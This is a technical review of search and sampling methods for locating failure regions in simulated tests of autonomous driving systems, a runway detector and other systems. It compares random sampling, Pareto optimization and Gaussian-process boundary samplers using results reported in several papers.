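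Many driving tests optimize several objectives at once. A scenario is Pareto optimal if no other scenario is worse for the car on one objective and at least as bad on the rest. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) argues that searching for Pareto-optimal scenarios can't cover a failure region well. With two parameters and two objectives, the failures fill an area, but the Pareto-optimal scenarios form at most a curve.

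Having fewer dimensions than the scenario space is not a problem in itself, since a failure boundary in a two-dimensional space is also only a curve. But a complete map of the boundaries shows which scenarios fail, because the boundaries enclose every failure region. A complete set of Pareto-optimal scenarios does not show this, and it can leave out a whole region if every failure there is milder than one found elsewhere.

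The argument also applies only to where the search ends up, not to every scenario it runs on the way, so Sorokin and colleagues tested the argument by counting all the failures found during each search.

### Random sampling against Pareto optimization

The main test system was an industrial automated valet parking system, simulated in a scenario where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The three parameters were the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. The objectives were the car's smallest distance from the pedestrian and its speed at that moment. The second was a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, tested with altered images of the number 5.

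For the parking system, they ran a grid of 15,625 scenarios, with 25 values of each parameter, and used the failing ones as the reference set. Their measure, Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), is

CID = (1 / |Z|) Σ d(z)

where Z is the reference set and d(z) is the distance from a reference failure z to the nearest failure the search found. Lower values are better. In an illustration with two failure regions, a search that covered both well scored 0.084. One that covered a single region well and missed the other scored 0.237, worse than the 0.163 for a few scattered failures in both.

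Because CID is an average, it can stay low even when a sampler misses a small failure region. If the region holds 1% of the reference failures and lies 0.5 from the nearest failure found, missing it adds only about 0.005 to CID.

Sorokin and colleagues compared random sampling with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that breeds new scenarios from the best earlier ones, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates towards good solutions. They also tried a version of NSGA-II that has an extra objective rewarding distance from earlier scenarios and replaces some of the weakest scenarios with random ones. They gave each search 2,000 runs and repeated it ten times. The table shows the average CID for three definitions of failure in the parking system.

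| Definition of failure | Share of grid that fails | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling had the lowest average every time, although under the strictest definition its lead over either version of NSGA-II was not statistically significant. It also did better than all three optimizers on the digit classifier. In one search with the loosest definition, Sorokin and colleagues found 429 failures with NSGA-II and only 89 with random sampling, but the 429 lay close together and covered much less of the failing space. NSGA-II still found its first failure sooner.

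Pareto search can beat random sampling when the goal is to find the Pareto-optimal scenarios. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations of input disturbances that degrade a system's performance while changing its input as little as possible. In one comparison, its search scored 0.704 on how quickly it recovered the known Pareto-optimal combinations, while random search scored 0.510.

Random sampling came first in the parking tests but last in the highway tests. One reason is that the expected number of failures differed. With 2,000 runs and a failing share of 3.6%, random sampling should find about 72 failures. In the highway test with the level-1 driver, it found very few. The measures also differ. A few well-spread failures are enough for a fairly low CID, but the ball-based measure needs many failing runs to fill a region. Neither result shows how a boundary sampler would score on CID.

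### Waymo's search of recorded drives

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, developed at the driverless-car company Waymo, that searches 44,911 short segments of recorded driving for those in which the simulated car comes closest to a collision. The researchers simulated the traffic in each segment 32 times and recorded the shortest time to collision in each simulation. They scored each segment by the 25th percentile of those times and counted the lowest-scoring 1%, about 449 segments, as failures.

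The abstract calls these failures "issues". Each failing segment counts as one issue, so two nearly identical near misses at the same kind of junction count as two. This means the number of issues is not the number of separate failure regions.

The method, BAMS, uses a Gaussian process and a rule much like stepwise uncertainty reduction, which chooses the runs that should most reduce the average uncertainty about which segments fail. BAMS can also run a reduced version of a segment, with five simulations instead of 32, and it divides the expected benefit of a run by the computation required. To save computing time, it searches six clusters of similar segments separately and then picks the best candidates overall, so clustering doesn't guarantee that every kind of segment gets a run.

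After training on the equivalent of 50 full runs, the surrogate guided a random draw of about 2,250 segments, giving likely failures a higher chance of selection. The draw found 51.1% of all the failures, while Monte Carlo sampling, which picks segments purely at random, found 4.8%, which is the tenfold gain reported in the abstract. Since the draw takes 5% of the segments, random picks should find about 5% of the failures, and even a perfect method could find only 20 times as many.

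Most of the gain came from using a surrogate, even one trained on random runs. The table compares the share of failures found with random training runs and with runs the sampler chose.

| Training runs | Random choice | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs only | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Full and cheap runs | 46.0% | 51.1% |

Sinha and colleagues had simulations of every segment and knew all 449 failures, so they could have looked for missed regions by grouping the failures by similarity and reporting the share found in each group. They report only the overall share, so the 48.9% of failures that BAMS missed might be scattered among the ones it found, or might include entire kinds of near miss.

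They do report concentration in a rival approach, the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves a single bell-shaped distribution towards the most dangerous segments found so far. Its later runs had short times to collision on average, but it found only 9.6% of the failures. They conclude it had collapsed onto a subset of the failure regions.

Their synthetic test provides clearer evidence about BAMS. It has two separate failure regions of the same shape, which together contain 0.5% of 20,000 points. After training with a budget equivalent to 20 full runs, BAMS found essentially all the failures, so it must have found both regions. However, the test is fairly easy because the output falls steadily towards the nearer region from anywhere in the space.

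### Counting kinds of failure

Some recent driving studies sort failures into groups, which can show that the failures are concentrated in a few groups when a raw count would not. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (*SimFusion*, 2026) recorded features such as speeds and distances for each failing run and clustered the runs by similarity. In one test, a car had to brake for a crossing pedestrian, and each search was limited to three hours.

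| Search method | Average failures per search | Share of clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 60% |
| Detailed simulator and surrogate | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% |

Adding a surrogate more than doubled the number of failures found but still missed most of the clusters. The surrogate replaces a simulation whenever it confidently predicts a pass or a failure, so a region it wrongly labels safe may never be simulated. That may explain some of the missed clusters. SimFusion instead predicts whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree, and uses the fast one only when they probably will.

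The clusters come from the pooled failures of all the methods, so the total leaves out any kind of failure that every method missed. Two clusters may also belong to one connected failure region, because the clustering uses what happened during a run, not the scenario's parameters.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway and grouped collisions by their sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking. For each controller, about 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 groups. The *Dynasto* method found about 20% more groups than one that searched for starting positions and the other car's behaviour at the same time. There was no reference map, so we don't know how many groups it missed.

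Even scenarios that look different can be logically equivalent. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios in which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

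## Simulators that report only pass or fail

In the highway-merging tests, near misses probably led the surrogate towards crash regions before any run had crashed. Some simulators give no such warning. For example, a program that looks for a runway in a camera image either finds the runway or doesn't, so a run just outside a failure region returns the same result as a run far from it.

### What a margin adds

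Suppose a car passes an obstacle with 3 metres to spare in one scenario, 2 metres in the next and 1 metre in a third. A surrogate fitted to the distances predicts a collision a little further in the same direction, while one fitted to the pass/fail labels predicts another pass, because all three of its data points are passes.

The lack of a smooth output matters most when the failure region is small. In the tests by Cole and colleagues, most searches began with no failing seeds, and the sampler found failures by following smooth outputs towards the threshold. With only pass/fail labels, it would have had to search at random until it found a failure, which would have taken 1,000 runs on average for a region that fills 0.1% of the space.

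Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford (2022), in *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions*, compared the two kinds of surrogate on a simulation of a car joining a main road at a T-junction, where about 3.8% of scenarios fail. A surrogate that used the distance between the cars met the stopping rule after 81 runs on average and estimated the failure probability accurately. A classifier that received only the failure labels learned more slowly. It eventually reached an F1 score of 0.98, but after 150 adaptive runs some of its predicted labels were still too uncertain for it to stop. The test measured how fast each sampler mapped the failures and did not count separate failure regions.

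A numerical output helps only if it changes gradually. Betti and colleagues simulated a genetic switch that settles into one of two states, so its output jumps. Straddle, which used the numerical output, never reached an F1 score of 0.95 in 250 runs from any set of seeds. Samplers that used only the labels did much better.

### The prior mean in untested space

A Gaussian process predicts its prior mean in regions far from any data. When the simulator reports only pass or fail, the choice of prior mean largely determines whether the sampler ever tests those regions.

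In this example, a candidate C is far from every run. Values above the threshold of 0 mean success, and the prior standard deviation is 1.

| Prior mean | Failure probability at C | Entropy at C | Straddle score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.01 | −1.04 |

Candidate A, on the known boundary in the earlier example, has an entropy of 1.00 and a straddle score of 0.10. If the prior mean is 2, both rules select A. If the prior mean is 0, the straddle rule selects C, and the entropy rule scores A and C equally.

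In practice, the sampler usually resolves that tie by choosing C. Suppose the run nearest to C passed, with an output of 1, and is three length-scales away under a squared-exponential kernel. The predicted value at C is then 0.011, and its entropy is just below 1. A candidate near A with a standard deviation of 0.05 has higher entropy only if its predicted value is within about 0.0006 of the threshold. Few candidates on a random list are that close, but an exact search for the maximum entropy would still find the known boundary.

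Estimating the prior from the labels can remove this advantage. Suppose 19 of 20 widely spaced runs pass, and the surrogate codes a pass as 1 and a failure as −1. The labels then have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. With these as the prior mean and standard deviation, C has a failure probability of 2% and a straddle score of −0.05. If all 20 runs pass, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is zero, so the surrogate assigns zero probability to failure everywhere.

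A prior of one half also has a drawback at the edges of the space. *Classification of Computer Models with Labelled Outputs* (2020) warns that with a constant prior mean close to zero, the prediction can easily change sign there and produce the wrong label. The paper recommends a linear or quadratic prior mean where the data allow it. This may label the edges more accurately, but if the trend confidently predicts success there, the sampler is less likely to check them.

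*Multi-fidelity classification using Gaussian processes* (2019) warns that always sampling where the class probability is 0.5 makes a search highly sensitive to its first samples. To address this, it includes the surrogate's uncertainty in the score, as straddle does.

### A surrogate that starts at one half

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a sampler designed mainly for systems that return only success or failure. The sampler replaces each failure with a number slightly below 1 and each success with a number slightly above 0. It then fits a Gaussian process to the log-odds of these numbers and converts the predictions back into probabilities of failure. The prior mean of the log-odds is zero, so the model predicts a failure probability of one half in untested space.

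The kernel is Matérn with smoothness ½, so the correlation at distance *d* is exp(−*d*/ℓ). Moss and colleagues fix the length-scale ℓ at exp(−1/10), or about 0.90, instead of estimating it from the labels. For example, suppose a pass is entered as a failure probability of 0.01 and the only run so far passed. The estimated failure probability is then 15% one length-scale away, 35% at two and 44% at three.

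With only pass/fail labels, maximum likelihood would push the length-scale towards infinity if every run so far has passed. Fixing the length-scale prevents this, but the fixed value can also be wrong. On a test function whose parameters run from 0 to 10, a length-scale of 0.90 is 9% of the range, which may be too long for a narrow failure region or needlessly short for a wide one.

At each iteration, the sampler chooses one scenario with each of three rules. Let *q* be the predicted failure probability, σ the standard deviation, and *L* the operational likelihood, meaning how common a scenario is in real use. The weight is *w* = *L*^(1/(α*t*)), where *t* is the iteration number and α is a constant.

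1. **Exploration** picks the scenario with the highest σ × *w*.
2. **Boundary refinement** picks the scenario with the highest (*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.1σ) × *w*.
3. **Failure sampling** takes all scenarios where *q* + 0.1σ is at least 0.5 and draws one at random, favouring common scenarios and those with a high *q* + 0.1σ.

The sampler first concentrates on common scenarios. As *t* grows, *w* approaches 1 everywhere, and the first two rules treat rare scenarios more equally.

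The prior of one half affects refinement and failure sampling as well as exploration. In untested space *q* is 0.5 and σ is 0.90. Without the weight, the refinement score there is 0.34, while a densely sampled boundary scores only slightly above 0.25, so even the refinement rule should explore. Untested space also passes the test for failure sampling, because 0.5 + 0.09 is above 0.5.

### The three rules singly and together

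Moss and colleagues tested every combination of the rules on a function with two separate square failure regions, one less likely in operation than the other. They gave each search 90 runs and averaged the results over five random seeds. The spread score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the runs fill the scenario space.

| Rules | Runs that failed | Error in failure probability | Spread | Labels correct |
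|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4% | 0.233 | 98.0% |
| Refinement | 41% | 94% | 0.056 | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% | 0.066 | 96.0% |
| Exploration and refinement | 19% | 18% | 0.159 | 98.0% |
| Refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 25% | 0.087 | 96.5% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10% | 0.163 | 97.6% |
| All three | 30% | 4% | 0.138 | 97.8% |

Refinement alone had the largest error and the poorest spread. Moss and colleagues conclude that refinement needs exploration "to avoid exploiting a single failure mode". The label accuracy supports this. About 5% of uniform random runs fail on this function, so a surrogate that labelled every scenario as passing would be right about 95% of the time, and refinement alone did only slightly better. The results don't show how many of the five refinement-only searches missed a region entirely.

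The operational likelihood may explain why refinement got stuck despite the prior of one half. On this function, common scenarios cluster around the centre, with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. Suppose a known boundary passes through the centre, where σ is 0.2, and an untested scenario lies four units away. If α is 1, the boundary scores 0.27 at the tenth iteration and the untested scenario 0.15. The untested scenario's score overtakes the boundary's at about the 35th iteration. If α is 0.3, it doesn't overtake the boundary's within 90 iterations.

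In another test, Moss and colleagues used a uniform operational likelihood, so the weight had no effect. Refinement alone mapped a failure region with a complicated outline in 300 runs. This result fits the explanation, but it is a single illustration on a different function.

Exploration alone estimated the failure probability with an error of 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for all three rules together, but five searches are too few to tell whether that difference is real. With all three rules, the sampler found about seven times as many failures as with exploration alone, and the most likely failure it found was about eight times as likely to occur in operation.

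Moss and colleagues also tested all three rules on three two-parameter functions, repeating each 999-run search three times. On the two squares, the surrogate labelled essentially every scenario correctly, so the sampler had found both regions. On a function with three separate regions, it labelled 99.84% correctly. The smallest of these regions fills roughly 0.7% of the space, so missing it would have caused an error larger than the 0.16% observed.

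These longer tests are easier than the 90-run comparison because the exploration rule alone contributes 333 runs, enough for an 18-by-18 grid. Surrogates fitted to 999 evenly spread or random runs also labelled about 99% of scenarios correctly on all three functions. But their estimates of the failure probability on the two squares were off by 17% to 27%, compared with 0.7% for the adaptive sampler.

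Moss and colleagues then tested the sampler on the function with three regions using a graded output, which rises gradually towards failure instead of switching from 0 to 1. After 999 runs, the surrogate labelled 99.98% of scenarios correctly. The improvement may not come entirely from the graded output, because this test also used a uniform operational likelihood.

### A runway detector

The main application was a neural network that detects a runway in images from an aircraft's front camera, so that the aircraft can estimate its position during landing. Moss and colleagues generated the images in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A run fails if the network does not detect the runway.

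In 999 runs, the sampler found 571 failures in several separate regions. Moss and colleagues estimate that the detector fails in 0.58% of approaches, so 999 randomly chosen approaches would have produced about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. They report that the method is helping to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

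The sampler found several separate failure regions, which is good evidence that it did not stay at the first boundary it found, but it may have missed others. If its 333 exploration runs were spread evenly, they would be about a third of a degree and a fifth of a nautical mile apart, and a smaller region could fit between them without affecting any of the labels. The exploration rule also favours common approaches at first, so the gaps were probably wider at unusual angles.

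### Straddle mixed with random runs

Random runs are another way to keep a label-based sampler searching. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a method for certifying a set of starting conditions. An engineer first uses a simplified model to work out which conditions should be safe. The method then puts an upper bound on how often a more detailed simulation fails within that set.

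To locate the failures, the sampler fits a Gaussian process to labels of 1 for failure and 0 for success. With probability γ, it picks a starting condition uniformly at random. The stated purpose of this step is to "mitigate local convergence". Otherwise, it uses the straddle rule with a threshold of 0.5.

Dietrich and colleagues' formula includes an explicit prior mean, which affects the straddle score of untested space when labels are 0 and 1. If 5% of runs fail, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.22. With that as the prior standard deviation, untested space scores −0.07 if the prior mean is 0 and 0.43 if it is 0.5. They report neither the prior mean they used nor γ.

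They then draw a new sample to calculate the bound, partly from the area where the surrogate predicts failure and partly from the ordinary distribution of starting conditions. They weight each result to correct for oversampling the predicted failures.

The first test was a car that must brake behind another car. The safe set assumed strong braking, but the simulated car braked less strongly and failed from 0.845% of the starting conditions. As the number of runs *N* grew, the gap between the new bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly as 1/*N*, while the gap for a standard bound from purely random runs shrank at a rate close to 1/√*N*. The second test was a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and a true failure rate of about 1.37%. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the standard bound was 1.43%.

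Neither test isolated the effect of the random runs in the search, because Dietrich and colleagues did not repeat the search with γ set to zero or compare different values. Lock-in would also be hard to detect from the final bound. In the drone test, 85% of the final sample came from the ordinary distribution, so the bound accounts for failures even where the search missed them. If a search had locked onto one region, the bound would still have been valid, but probably looser. The predicted failure area did leave out some of the drone's failures, which Dietrich and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate surrogate.

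### Responses that vary from run to run

Some systems can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for experiments on human perception in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*. A participant says which side of a screen shows a faint pattern, and the answer is right or wrong. The aim is to find the conditions under which the participant is right 75% of the time.

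They compared rules that predict the effect of a response before collecting it. A local rule, like cSUR in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, scores a scenario only by how much one response there should reduce the uncertainty about that scenario. A global rule adds up the expected effect over 500 points across the space, much as the averaging rules do for continuous outputs.

Straddle and the local entropy rule were among the best methods with two parameters but did badly with more. The local entropy rule was much worse than evenly spread sampling on a six-parameter test, and straddle and both local rules were much worse than evenly spread sampling on an eight-parameter test. None of the three beat evenly spread sampling on a six-parameter model of a real person's vision. The global entropy rule performed well throughout, as did a global rule that scores the expected change in the estimated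 size of the region below the threshold.

The local entropy rule kept sampling near the edges of the scenario space, where the surrogate is most uncertain. On the six-parameter test function, 99% of its samples had at least one parameter within 5% of its minimum or maximum. The figure was 80% for the global entropy rule, 55% for the rule based on the region's size and 47% for evenly spread sampling.

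The mechanism here is similar to that of lock-in at a failure boundary, though the problem is different. The score stays high however often the sampler returns. Letham and colleagues explain that individual responses carry too little information to lower the uncertainty at the edges. If a participant is right 75% of the time, a single response has a standard deviation of 0.43, and it takes about 75 responses to estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.05. A simulator that always gives the same answer for the same input would not cause this difficulty, since repeating a run adds no information.

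More seeds helped the local entropy rule. On the six-parameter function, it did far worse than evenly spread sampling when 10 of its 750 samples were seeds, and slightly better when 250 were. It still didn't match the global rules, which did best with few seeds. Letham and colleagues recommend including evenly spread or random sampling in every comparison of boundary searches, because these methods are often hard to beat when there are many parameters.

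### Following a boundary that is already known

Betti and colleagues designed a label-based search that covers the whole length of a boundary. Their support vector machine calculates a number *f* for every scenario, which is positive on one side of the predicted boundary, negative on the other and zero on the boundary. On the wavy boundaries, they tested the margin-based rule, which picks the candidates with *f* closest to zero.

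The new method treats β*f*²/2 as the height of a landscape, so that the predicted boundary runs along the bottom of a valley. It then uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to simulate particles moving through the valley. The walls push a particle back if it drifts away from the boundary, but it can move freely along the valley floor. A larger β makes the walls steeper. Ten particles supply 2,000 candidate positions without running the simulator. The sampler then runs the simulator on a batch of candidates that lie far from one another and from earlier runs.

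On the gentlest of those three boundaries, most of the gain came from spacing out the batch. A margin-based rule that used the same spacing step but chose from an ordinary list did almost as well as the continuous search. On the other two boundaries, which wind more, the continuous search did better, especially in reducing the largest gap between the true and predicted boundaries. Its advantage grew with the number of parameters. On the genetic switch, which has four, it was the only method to reach an F1 score of 0.99 from more than a negligible share of the starting samples.

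Each of the three wavy boundaries was in one piece, so the tests could not show whether the search would find a second boundary. Betti and colleagues write that it is not obvious why their method would "discover" one. Every particle starts near the boundary the classifier already predicts. If no seed landed in a second failure region, the classifier will usually predict no boundary there, so no particle will have a valley to follow.
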